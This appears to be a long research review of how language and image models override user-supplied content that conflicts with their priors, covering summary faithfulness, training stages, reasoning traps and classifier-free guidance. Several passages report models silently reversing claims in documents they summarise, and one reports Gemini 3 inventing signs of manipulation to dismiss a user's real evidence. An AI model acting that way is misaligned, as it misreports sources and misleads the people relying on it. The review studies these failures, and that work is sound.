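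Gaps also tended to grow with model size. In the Aya family, the gap was 14.3 points at 8 billion parameters and 21.1 at 32 billion. Zahraei and colleagues call this a "reverse scaling law", which is a strong term given that they compared only two sizes per family. Size alone doesn't determine the gap. In Tulu 3 before preference training, the gap fell from 6.3 points at 8 billion parameters to 4.2 at 70 billion. DeepSeek V3, which is much larger than any of the open models in the table, had a gap of 15.8 points, smaller than that of the 32-billion-parameter Aya model.

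### The effect of each training stage

Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 have public checkpoints from several stages of training. The table gives the gap in points after each stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Model | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
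| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled after DPO in all four models, and reinforcement learning undid little of the increase. In Tulu 3 70B, the share of faithful summaries of opposing documents on sensitive subjects fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

In this model, DPO seems to have made silent reversal, already the most common failure, much more common. Hedging also rose, from 2.3% to 4.9%, so Zahraei and colleagues' own figures for this model don't show that DPO "trains away the hedges and disclaimers" that would have made an override visible.

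The system prompt, a general instruction placed before the user's request, also affected the results. The 46.9% figure comes from tests that began with "You are a helpful assistant". Without that sentence, Tulu 3 70B reversed 27.2% of the sensitive claims and more often inserted labels such as "falsely". For most models, the sentence changed the overall gap by no more than about five points.

Sharpening is unlikely to explain a change this large. The program took the most probable token at each step, and raising the token probabilities to a power does not change which token is most probable. Sharpening whole responses can shift individual tokens, but only somewhat. More than half of the summaries of sensitive claims went from faithful to unfaithful, so preference training probably created a new leaning against these claims.

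A separate analysis of OLMo 3 7B points the same way. The researchers drew 128 summaries per document from the finished model, sorted them into faithful and unfaithful, and scored each one with the earlier checkpoints. The score of summary y for document x was

s(x, y) = [log P(y | x) − log P(y)] / number of tokens in y.

The score measures how much the document raises a summary's probability, so a summary gets no credit for being likely without the document. On sensitive claims, the preference for faithful summaries fell at the DPO stage and only partly recovered. Faithful summaries still won more than half of the comparisons at every stage.

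### Safety data and preference data

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference data often mark a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse response. To test the role of safety training, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Tulu 3's public data, with and without the examples in which a response showed caution, refusal or similar behaviour. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of data the same. The table shows the gap after DPO.

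| Claims | All data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Harmless | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Contested | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data lowered the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4 but barely changed the overall gap. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training is "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness on sensitive subjects, although about four fifths of the gap on those subjects remained without it. DPO also added nearly as much to the gap without safety data (11.5 points) as with it (12.1 points). Most of the effect must therefore come from something else, such as the other preference data or the model's own knowledge.

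The researchers then looked at what the training rewards, using Tulu 3's published reward model, a scoring model trained on human or machine preferences. For each opposing document, they used templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful response in two formats, and compared the scores. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested claims, 78.6% on sensitive claims, 50.0% on health misinformation and 23.1% on false everyday facts.

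The low figure for everyday facts suggests that the reward model favours true statements even when the task is to report a false one. For most of the false mathematical claims, it preferred the faithful response, perhaps because it could not detect that the claims were false. When the researchers used real model outputs instead of templates, it slightly preferred the unfaithful responses on sensitive claims, but the difference was not significant. The real corrections were fluent and well organised, which may have raised their scores regardless of content. DPO does not use a reward model, so these results are only indirect evidence about the pairs it learns from.

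People who compare responses may make the same mistake. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) cites earlier findings that preference datasets often don't account for factuality, even when annotators are instructed to consider it. An annotator who hasn't checked the source could easily prefer a summary that reverses the source's claim if the reversed claim is true.

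DPO itself doesn't have to make models unfaithful, and better preference pairs can help. Zahraei and colleagues reran DPO on the pre-DPO Tulu 3 8B checkpoint with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response faithfully summarized an opposing document. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the published DPO checkpoint. *TrueBrief* (2026) also found that DPO made small models' summaries more faithful when the pairs contrasted faithful text with carefully chosen errors.

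Despite this improvement, the model trained on faithful pairs still had a larger gap than the checkpoint from before DPO, whose gap was 6.3 points under the same test conditions. Zahraei and colleagues also did not measure how the new pairs affected the model's abilities or safety.

### Steering an internal direction

Zahraei and colleagues also changed the network's internal state directly, as in the experiments on attention heads. For 82 pairs of documents on sensitive subjects, they recorded Gemma 3 27B's list of numbers for the last token of each document, then subtracted the confirming version's list from the opposing version's. At layer 30, a single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in these differences.

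If x is the list and v is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

x′ = x − (x · v)v

removes the part of x that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers applied this to 30 sensitive documents, selected partly because the model's internal states for the two versions differed most. The number of faithful summaries rose from 18 to 28. Eleven of the 12 failures were repaired, and one good summary became unfaithful.

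In a separate test on 100 documents, pushing the model along a related direction at layer 25 raised faithfulness from 76% to 93%. The effect collapsed when the push was about twice the best strength.

These results show that the behaviour depends partly on something the network represents in a simple form, but not that the network has a general switch for faithfulness. One end of the direction corresponds to words such as "according", and the other to words such as "despite" and "unfortunately", so the direction may mainly separate reporting a source from distancing oneself from it. The repair count comes from keyword matching. When a language model judged the outputs instead, it identified only six initial failures and counted four as repaired.

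### Telling the model to add no opinion

To test whether asking for a faithful summary helps, the researchers told 15 of the checkpoints to "report ONLY what the document states" and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". The median improvement on opposing documents was 8.8 points. GPT-4o rose from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek V3 from 83.2% to 97.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 75.5%.

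The instruction could still fail completely. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. Despite the instruction, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found "consistent evidence refuting" this claim.

Four models became less faithful overall. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim about a social group accurately and added a separate note that the claim was wrong. When the instruction banned such notes, the model stopped adding them, but it did not always report the claim accurately without one, and its faithfulness on these documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. The instruction was meant to keep the model from changing the document, but it also removed the model's way of disagreeing while leaving the content intact. This suggests that a prompt should allow a separate note even if it forbids corrections within the summary.

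Results were mixed on other tasks, in which Zahraei and colleagues asked models to answer a question from the document, choose whether the document supported a claim, or extract the conclusion in the document's own words. Across the open checkpoints, the average gap on sensitive claims was 30.6 points for answering questions and 33.0 for choosing whether a claim was supported, although both prompts included an instruction to rely only on the document.

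Extraction narrowed the gap for most of the open models. Llama 3.1 70B's overall gap fell from 26.1 points for summaries to 2.5 for extraction, and the gap for the DPO version of Tulu 3 70B fell from 31.2 to 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap rose to 45.4 points.

### Reasoning before the summary

Telling the models to think step by step about what the document claims before summarising it widened the gap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Reversing claims is a dangerous kind of failure, and the model most prone to it was Tulu 3 70B after DPO, one of the other five checkpoints. It reversed 46.9% of sensitive claims without step-by-step reasoning and 22.3% with it.

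Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most with reasoning, faithfully summarising only 10.3% of the opposing documents and 42.4% of the confirming ones. Both figures fell by about the same amount, so the gap stayed at about 32 points. When reasoning about opposing documents, Claude argued 65.1% of the time that the source was untrustworthy, for instance because it was misinformation, fabricated or a test. It then often described the document as fictional or propaganda.

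Claude had good reason to be suspicious, because the researchers had made up the documents, which describe a grand study without giving any data. Still, the user had asked what the document says, and Claude could have raised its suspicion in a separate warning instead of replacing the summary.

GPT-4o's reasoning more often included no warning that the summary would change the claim. In 13.4% of cases, it covered matters such as the document's structure without mentioning the change. All three commercial models examined very rarely committed to a faithful summary in their reasoning and then wrote an unfaithful one.

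### Softening in real text

Official-sounding templates may provoke stronger responses than ordinary writing, so Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, averaging 38 words. Without reasoning, 37.2% to 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful. Silent reversals almost disappeared, with two in 4,592 responses across both the reasoning and non-reasoning conditions.

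The seven models did not include Tulu 3, which reversed the most claims in the main experiment. Still, Llama 3.1 70B reversed 24.6% of the sensitive claims in the templates under matching conditions but only 0.3% of the posts. Here too, reasoning lowered the average rate of unfaithful summaries, from 40.9% to 30.5%.

Most of the failures on real posts were hedges. The scoring rules count phrases such as "claims" and "according to the document" as failures when the source presents something as established. That makes sense for a report that a study "confirmed" a result, but "the author claims" is a normal way to summarise a Reddit post, and many readers would call it accurate. The posts also have no confirming versions, so it is unclear how often the models would have hedged a true claim.

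Other studies have found that models make unrequested changes to human writing. For *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues collected 23,347 sentences containing slang, slurs and other sensitive expressions, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, but it often softened the language.

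Linguists rated a sample on a four-step scale from polite to taboo, without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. Paraphrasing lowered the ratings of derogatory sentences by an average of 0.87 steps and taboo ones by 1.7. Taboo sentences can only move down the scale, so inconsistent ratings would produce some of this drop. But polite sentences, which can only move up, rose by just 0.16 steps, so most of the softening is probably real.

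Models can also change the meaning of inoffensive text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models significantly altered the meaning of people's essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. Neither study tested the models on matched texts they agreed with, so these changes may reflect a stylistic preference rather than disagreement with the content.

### Why the Czech and Slovak study found so little

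Kochelka and colleagues measured a small penalty, 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It is probably small partly because the models don't know the local facts, whereas nearly every model has learned that the Earth is not flat. The penalty also disappears for contested claims, on which models have no firm belief.

Lack of knowledge is not a full explanation, though. Kochelka and colleagues also grouped the scores by what each model itself believed about the record. The two largest models averaged 4.94 on records they had labelled true and 4.92 on records they had labelled false, so they expressed even the claims they disbelieved almost perfectly. (They may have held these beliefs only weakly.)

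The task probably matters more, because a model that compresses 264 words into one sentence has to choose what to include and how to phrase it, and its own view can influence those choices. The Czech and Slovak records were short lists of facts, and the prompt required every value to appear unchanged. The closest task in the study by Zahraei and colleagues is extraction, and its average gap was only about 5 points across the 18 open checkpoints with a result.

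The scoring makes the two results look further apart than they are. Kochelka and colleagues' judge took off one point for a single wrong value in an otherwise accurate sentence. An average penalty of 0.049 could therefore mean one extra error in about 5% of outputs, which is close to the gap for extraction. The comparison is rough because the studies define errors differently.

The subjects also differed. A model has a reason to refuse or soften a false claim about vaccines, but not a wrong date for a battle. The gap still averaged 16.8 points for harmless claims, so the effect does not require a sensitive subject, though sensitivity nearly doubles its size.

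Finally, the studies had no model in common, and newer models may be more faithful. DeepSeek V3 had a gap of 15.8 points in summaries. When Kochelka and colleagues had the later DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview write sentences from their records, its average score was 4.94 for true records and 4.91 for false ones. The task also changed, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the model.

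## Does step-by-step reasoning prevent the override?

Step-by-step reasoning widened the faithfulness gap in most of the checkpoints that Zahraei and colleagues tested. One might still expect it to reduce overrides, for two reasons. A model that writes out the conditions of a problem before solving it puts a second copy of them close to the answer, and Sun and colleagues found that repeating a contradicting passage made models more likely to use it. The model can also check a draft answer against the conditions.

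But the reasoning is generated text too, so the prior influences it as well. If c is the context, r the reasoning and a the answer, then

P(a | c) = sum over all r of P(r | c) × P(a | c, r).

Step-by-step reasoning makes the right answer more likely if it accepts an unusual condition and less likely if it explains the condition away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model follows such a condition 60% of the time when it answers directly, 95% of the time after accepting it, and 5% of the time after explaining it away. Reasoning then helps only if the model explains the condition away in fewer than about 39% of cases.

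### How models reason a condition away

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on well-known problems with altered conditions. Its dataset, ReasoningTrap, has 84 competition problems and 80 puzzles. The competition problems began as 1,100 variants of 220 originals, proposed by a language model. A second model and then a person removed any that were inconsistent, unsolvable or had the same answer as the original. The puzzles are variations on ten classics, usually altered so that the answer becomes trivial. One puzzle mentions a rumour that one of 12 coins is heavier than the rest but states that all the coins are identical, so the correct answer to "which coin is heavier?" is none of them.

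Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models depart from the stated conditions:

- Interpretation overload: the model tries several readings of the question instead of accepting the plain one, and may switch between them partway through.
- Input distrust: the model assumes that the question contains a typing error, a bad translation or some other mistake.
- Partial instruction attention: the model uses only some of the conditions, typically the later or more prominent ones.

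An altered Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows input distrust at work. In the classic version, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The altered prompt says outright that this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The reasoning then goes wrong in four steps:

1. The model recognises the classic puzzle, because the rest of the text resembles it.
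2. The sentence denying the resemblance conflicts with that recognition.
3. The model resolves the conflict by treating the sentence as a typo.
4. It solves the classic puzzle, in which n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves (seven for three discs).

The answer will still be wrong even if the fourth step is flawless. The third step restates the error-correction account, but it depends on a very unlikely slip, since hardly anyone denies by accident that a problem is the Tower of Hanoi.

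Another example alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem, which starts with one pair of rabbits and has the number of pairs grow as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A model without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. Few published puzzles have trivial answers, so there was some reason to doubt the literal reading, but the user had stated the condition plainly.

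### Reasoning models against their plain counterparts

The table shows results on the altered puzzles. A judging model read the start of each response to decide whether the tested model had noticed the conditions.

| Model (plain / reasoning) | Correct, plain | Correct, reasoning | Noticed, plain | Noticed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 73.0% | 97.7% |
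| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 80.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |

When the two Qwen3 models reasoned at length, they recognized the user's conditions more often but did not reliably follow them, and their accuracy fell by more than 25 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy barely fell, so long reasoning does not by itself cause the drop.

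Every model, including those not trained to reason at length, received a prompt to reason step by step. The comparison is therefore between brief reasoning and the much longer reasoning that some models learn in training. It provides little evidence about how models perform when they answer without reasoning first.

Jang and colleagues prefer a measure that counts only attempts in which the model recognized the conditions. By that measure, the reasoning version scored lower than its counterpart in every puzzle comparison, even for QwQ-32B, whose overall accuracy was 8 points higher. The measure separates overrides from misreadings, which suits their question, but both kinds of error matter to users.

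Accuracy also fell on the altered competition problems, by about 22 points for Qwen3-235B on those from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. These results are less trustworthy, because the answer key contains mistakes. One problem asks for every x that satisfies

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2.

The paper prints six of these problems with solutions, and three have a faulty question or answer key. In one, the key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would lose the point. Another asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9, with six consecutive digits in the numerator. The key gives 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4) / (7×8×9) is smaller, at 1/84. A third asks for a least value that doesn't exist.

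### The length of the reasoning

Jang and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short and made it answer at once. The table shows its accuracy on the original and altered AIME problems.

| Reasoning limit | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| None | 29.6% | 72.8% |

Longer reasoning improved results on the original versions but worsened them on the altered ones. One possible reason is that each paragraph gives the model another chance to abandon the condition. If the probability of this were 2% per paragraph and the model never returned to the condition, it would have abandoned it in 18% of cases after 10 paragraphs and in 64% after 50.

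The text of the reasoning is consistent with this. The researchers measured whether each paragraph was closer to a solution of the original problem or of the altered one. In responses with wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original grew as the reasoning went on. But a model already solving the original problem will write sentences that resemble that problem's solution, so the measurement shows when the drift happens but not why.

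More reasoning sometimes helps. OpenAI's o4-mini has an adjustable effort setting, and on altered problems from MATH500, another collection of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 26.5% at low effort to 38.5% at high effort. On the AIME problems, it rose from 19.1% at low effort to 25.0% at medium, then fell to 22.8% at high.

Jang and colleagues also improved accuracy by reminding Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. They tried three wordings of the reminder, which raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, with little change on the originals. The rigid behaviour persisted, as they stress, but the best wording brought accuracy close to the 43.4% that the model scored with its long reasoning turned off.

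### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, calling him "my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, a possibility many people overlook. In July 2025, Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that they had altered the riddle to state that the boy's father was the surgeon. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system that led the study, some commercial models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. The riddle is meant to expose an assumption about gender, so nearly every telling in the training data leads to that answer.

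The researchers also altered a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the new version the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Unlike a wrong answer to a riddle, this mistake could do harm by leading a hospital into a dispute with parents who agree with it.

Models released in 2026 still make such mistakes. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removes the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

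Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals. About nine tenths of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. The altered riddles still end with phrases that hint at a trick, such as "How is this possible?", but the people in the study read the same phrases.

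Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy on the altered riddles, so knowing the originals doesn't make the failure inevitable.

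Sometimes the unusual condition is only implied. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is the usual advice for a short distance, but the car has to be there to be washed. Models averaged 40% on questions with such hidden physical constraints.

Fascendini and colleagues did not turn on any model's thinking mode, so their results do not show whether long reasoning would have helped. The closest evidence on the strongest models of autumn 2026 comes from visual mazes. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 mazes with a very high reasoning setting. Astra solved 11 and Opus 5.5 solved seven, more than any earlier model, but a switch and gate hurt their performance more than it had hurt that of earlier models. The study attributes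 this to "applying a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object". Long reasoning evidently does not remove the habit, though navigating a maze differs from following a written condition. How often these two models override the facts in an altered riddle is still unknown.

### Facts newer than the training data

Unlike a puzzle's conditions, a user's claim about a recent event can be false, and a model without a search tool cannot check it. If the claim concerns a time after the training data end, a true report and an invented one may seem equally unlikely given that data. Most training texts that treat a year after that point as the present were presumably fiction, forecasts or mistakes.

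The current date should be easier, because a model could work out that time has passed. According to Stuff, a technology magazine, GPT-5.5's built-in knowledge runs to 1 December 2025, so every user of the released model is writing later than that. A model should base its prior for the date on when people use models, not on which dates are common in its training data. A user who says it is now a year after the cutoff is then making an ordinary claim.

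In November 2025, a day before the release of Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy tried the model, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results. The model replied that he was trying to trick it and that the evidence was fabricated, and it listed supposed signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the current headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

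Some doubt was reasonable, since anyone can fake a screenshot. The list of signs is more troubling, because the model produced false evidence to support a conclusion it couldn't check.

Users have found similar distrust of their input in the models' written reasoning. In April 2025, a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, quoted reasoning that blamed the date 2025 on the user's system clock. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when Gemini 3 was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter, its reasoning treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario".

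A model can doubt the supplied facts in its reasoning and still use them in its answer. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, describes asking Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, although its reasoning had dismissed the search results as satire or an alternate reality. For another question, its reasoning treated the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. The writer found the final answers nearly always reasonable, so the model was following its context here while treating it as hypothetical. These anecdotes come from people who noticed something odd, and they don't show how often such behavior occurs.

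Chatbots also denied real news in January 2026, when *Wired* asked several of them about US forces' capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro hours after it happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn’t happen." In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus notes that ChatGPT blamed the supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. He adds that Perplexity also failed, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

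More reasoning would probably not have fixed this, because the missing step was a search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the difference was probably whether the system ran a search. CJR also objects to the wording of the denials, which could persuade users that someone had misled them.

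Outdated answers were still common in mid-2026. In tests reported by Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, Qwen's German answer gave the iPhone 16 as Apple's current series "as of July 2026", ten months after the iPhone 17 came out. The English answer on the same day was correct. The German answer repeated an old fact rather than overriding a new one, but the current date made the old fact look freshly checked.

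## How does guidance strength weigh the request against the prior?

Changing how the program combines the model's predictions can also give an unusual condition more influence, without retraining or written reasoning. Nearly all large image generators do this through classifier-free guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method. An earlier method needed a separate classifier, a network trained to label noisy images, to push each picture toward the requested label.

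Ho and Salimans did without the classifier by sometimes hiding the caption during training. The same network then learns to estimate the noise both with a caption and without one. To make a picture, the program repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the noise in the current picture with the prompt.
2. Estimate the noise in the same picture without the prompt.
3. Start at the second estimate, move in a straight line to the first, and continue past it.
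4. Subtract part of the combined estimate from the picture.

If e(x) is the estimate without the prompt, e(x, c) the estimate with prompt c, and t the guidance strength, the combined estimate is

e(x) + t × [e(x, c) − e(x)] = (1 − t) × e(x) + t × e(x, c).

At a guidance strength of t = 0, the prompt has no effect, and at t = 1 the program uses its ordinary estimate with the prompt. "Guidance" usually refers to values above 1. Ho and Salimans wanted a counterpart to low-temperature sampling that would give up some variety for more convincing pictures. Their method also made the pictures match the prompt more closely.

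### The product formula

A noise estimate is proportional to the slope of the log-probability of the noisy picture, with the sign reversed. Adding multiples of two slopes corresponds to multiplying powers of two probabilities, so at each noise level the combined estimate belongs to the distribution

pₜ(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 − t) × p(x | c)^t.

When t is above 1, the exponent on p(x) is negative, and pictures that are likely without the prompt lose probability. The effect is easier to see in the odds between two features:

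guided odds = odds with the prompt × (odds with the prompt / odds without it)^(t − 1).

At t = 2, guidance therefore repeats the change that the prompt has already made.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a prompt asks for an unusual feature, and that the usual feature has a probability of 90% without the prompt and 60% with it. Ordinary sampling would then override the request 60% of the time. If we treat all pictures with the same feature as alike, then at t = 2 the requested feature gets a weight of 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 and the usual one gets 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4, so the requested feature appears in 1.6 / 2.0, or 80%, of pictures. The sharpening that typicality bias may cause would instead favor the usual feature, because it amplifies the 60–40 split without accounting for how far the prompt has shifted the probabilities.

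Now suppose someone asks for a wizard without a beard. The word "wizard" makes a beard more likely, and the model may respond to it more strongly than to "without a beard". The prompt as a whole might then raise the share of bearded figures from 50% to 70%. At t = 2 the weights are 0.7² / 0.5 = 0.98 for a beard and 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.18 for no beard, so stronger guidance makes the override more common, with a beard in about 84% of pictures.

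Guidance amplifies what the model has learned the prompt means. If the model fails to encode an unusual detail in the prompt, the prompt doesn't change the odds of that detail appearing, and no guidance strength will make it more likely.

### Stereotypes

What a model has learned a prompt to mean includes social stereotypes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the bias in a group's share of the pictures into two parts:

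total bias = (share at strength t − share at a reference strength) + (share at the reference strength − target share).

The researchers call the first part guidance bias and the second model bias. In FLUX.2, a recent image generator, the majority group's share grew as they raised the guidance strength. An older model that other researchers had trained to produce balanced groups drifted from its target when the strength differed from the one used in that training.

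Their remedy changes the second of the four steps by replacing the empty prompt with one shifted along a direction, such as the difference between "male" and "female", so that the estimate without the prompt has about the same leaning as the estimate with it. If the same could be done for the wizard, beards would have a probability of 70% in both estimates, and guidance would leave it at 70% while still amplifying the rest of the prompt. The rise from 50% to 70% would remain because it comes from the prompt rather than from guidance.

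The shifts are evidence that guidance amplifies stereotypes. But the prompts in the main tests did not specify the sensitive attribute, so the shifts do not show how often guidance overrides a gender or race the user has stated.

### Real samplers only approximate the formula

The figures of 80% and 84% assume that the program samples pictures from the distribution given by the product formula. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither of two common sampling procedures does this. The formula describes each noise level separately, but the program generates a picture by passing through all the levels in turn, and guidance at one level changes what reaches the next.

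For procedures that add no fresh noise along the way, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact result. It is the product formula multiplied by

exp(−½ × t(t − 1) × D(x)),

where D(x) adds up the squared disagreement between the slopes with and without the prompt along the path to picture x, weighted by the rate at which noise changes. The correction disappears at t = 0 and t = 1. Above 1 it penalises pictures whose paths involve strong disagreement. An unusual request may well produce such disagreement, in which case real guidance would help it less than the formula predicts.

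Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that guidance distorts the results very little when the data have enough dimensions. In their account, guidance helps move a picture into the requested class early on. After that, the estimates with and without the prompt coincide, so guidance has no difference to amplify. In their simulations of two clusters, strong guidance overshot the target in 2 dimensions but hardly at all in 200. However, the argument assumes clearly separate classes, and pictures of dogs that differ by one leg may not form such classes. Their theory also predicts some overshoot and loss of variety when the number of dimensions is large but finite.

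### The cost in variety and realism

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains the loss of variety by following a picture from noise to finished image. It models the acceptable pictures for a prompt as several clusters of different sizes.

- Early on, noise hides the differences between clusters, and guidance pulls every picture toward their weighted average. This tends to leave it nearer the largest cluster.
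- In the middle, each picture settles into a cluster. Guidance speeds this up without changing which cluster a given starting point leads to, but few pictures are still near the small clusters.
- Late on, guidance pulls the pictures within each cluster closer together, which removes differences in fine detail.

For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", guidance that was strong throughout or only at the start gave mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours. Weak guidance at the start gave more varied rooms. In a test of the last stage, slight disturbances to half-finished pictures of a futuristic city left the flying cars nearly identical when late guidance was strong.

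Without the prompt, the model that Jin and colleagues analyse is equally likely to produce each cluster, so any imbalance between clusters comes from the prompt. Guidance increases that imbalance, as with the wizard's beard. In the earlier 90% example, the usual feature is even more likely under the prior than with the prompt, so guidance makes the rarer feature more likely. The loss of small clusters therefore does not mean that guidance suppresses every unusual request.

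Very strong guidance can also stop improving agreement with the prompt. When Jin and colleagues raised the strength from 3 to 9 with a small computing budget, the agreement score fell from 0.320 to 0.313. Colour saturation doubled from 0.28 to 0.57, and a measure of distance from real pictures worsened from 28.3 to 39.0. At strength 9, a schedule that was weak, then strong, then weak again avoided most of both increases, with a saturation of 0.30 and a distance of 30.3.

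The schedule also raised the variety score at strength 9 from 1.08 to 1.22. With constant guidance, however, the score was almost the same at strength 3 (1.07) as at strength 9, so it did not fall as the theory predicts. Distorted pictures may count as varied, which would hide some of the loss of variety.

Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, put a price on stronger guidance. They measure alignment by the log-probability that the model itself assigns to the prompt, given the picture. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pictures the model would produce at t = 1. They prove that the product formula gives the most alignment possible for any given cost, and that along this ideal curve

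extra cost / extra alignment = t − 1.

A small gain in alignment increases divergence by an equal amount at guidance strength t = 2, and by 5.25 times the gain at t = 6.25. No sampling method for the same model can improve on this trade-off, and in tests on pictures of zebras the ordinary sampler did worse at every strength.

Divergence here means distance from the model's unguided output. People do not necessarily prefer that output, and moderate guidance often makes pictures look better. The alignment measure also depends on how the model encodes the prompt. If the model has learned that wizards have beards, a bearded wizard may score as better aligned than a beardless one, even when the prompt asks for no beard.

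Metzer and colleagues show that variety falls faster for some prompts than for others as guidance strength rises. In FLUX.2, pictures of houses still had different buildings and framing at a strength of 13, but corgis in space all had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy by 6.25, a recommended setting. In an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, unusual prompts such as "a dog in space" gained alignment with less loss of variety than plain ones such as "a dog". That fits the 90% example, in which the prompt changed the odds a lot, but the pattern did not hold across models.

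Some of the lost variety depends on the random noise from which a picture starts. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, found across 1,000 prompts that variety tended to be lower when the starting noise produced a larger gap between the estimates with and without the prompt (a correlation of −0.4). Adjusting the noise to shrink that gap restored some variety. This helps someone who asked for a particular detail only if all the varied pictures keep it, which a variety score doesn't measure.

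### Two strengths in image editing

An editing tool receives a picture as well as an instruction, and each can have its own strength. InstructPix2Pix, which Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, trained on more than 450,000 machine-made examples of edits, combines three estimates. If I is the supplied picture, T the instruction, and a and b their strengths, the result is

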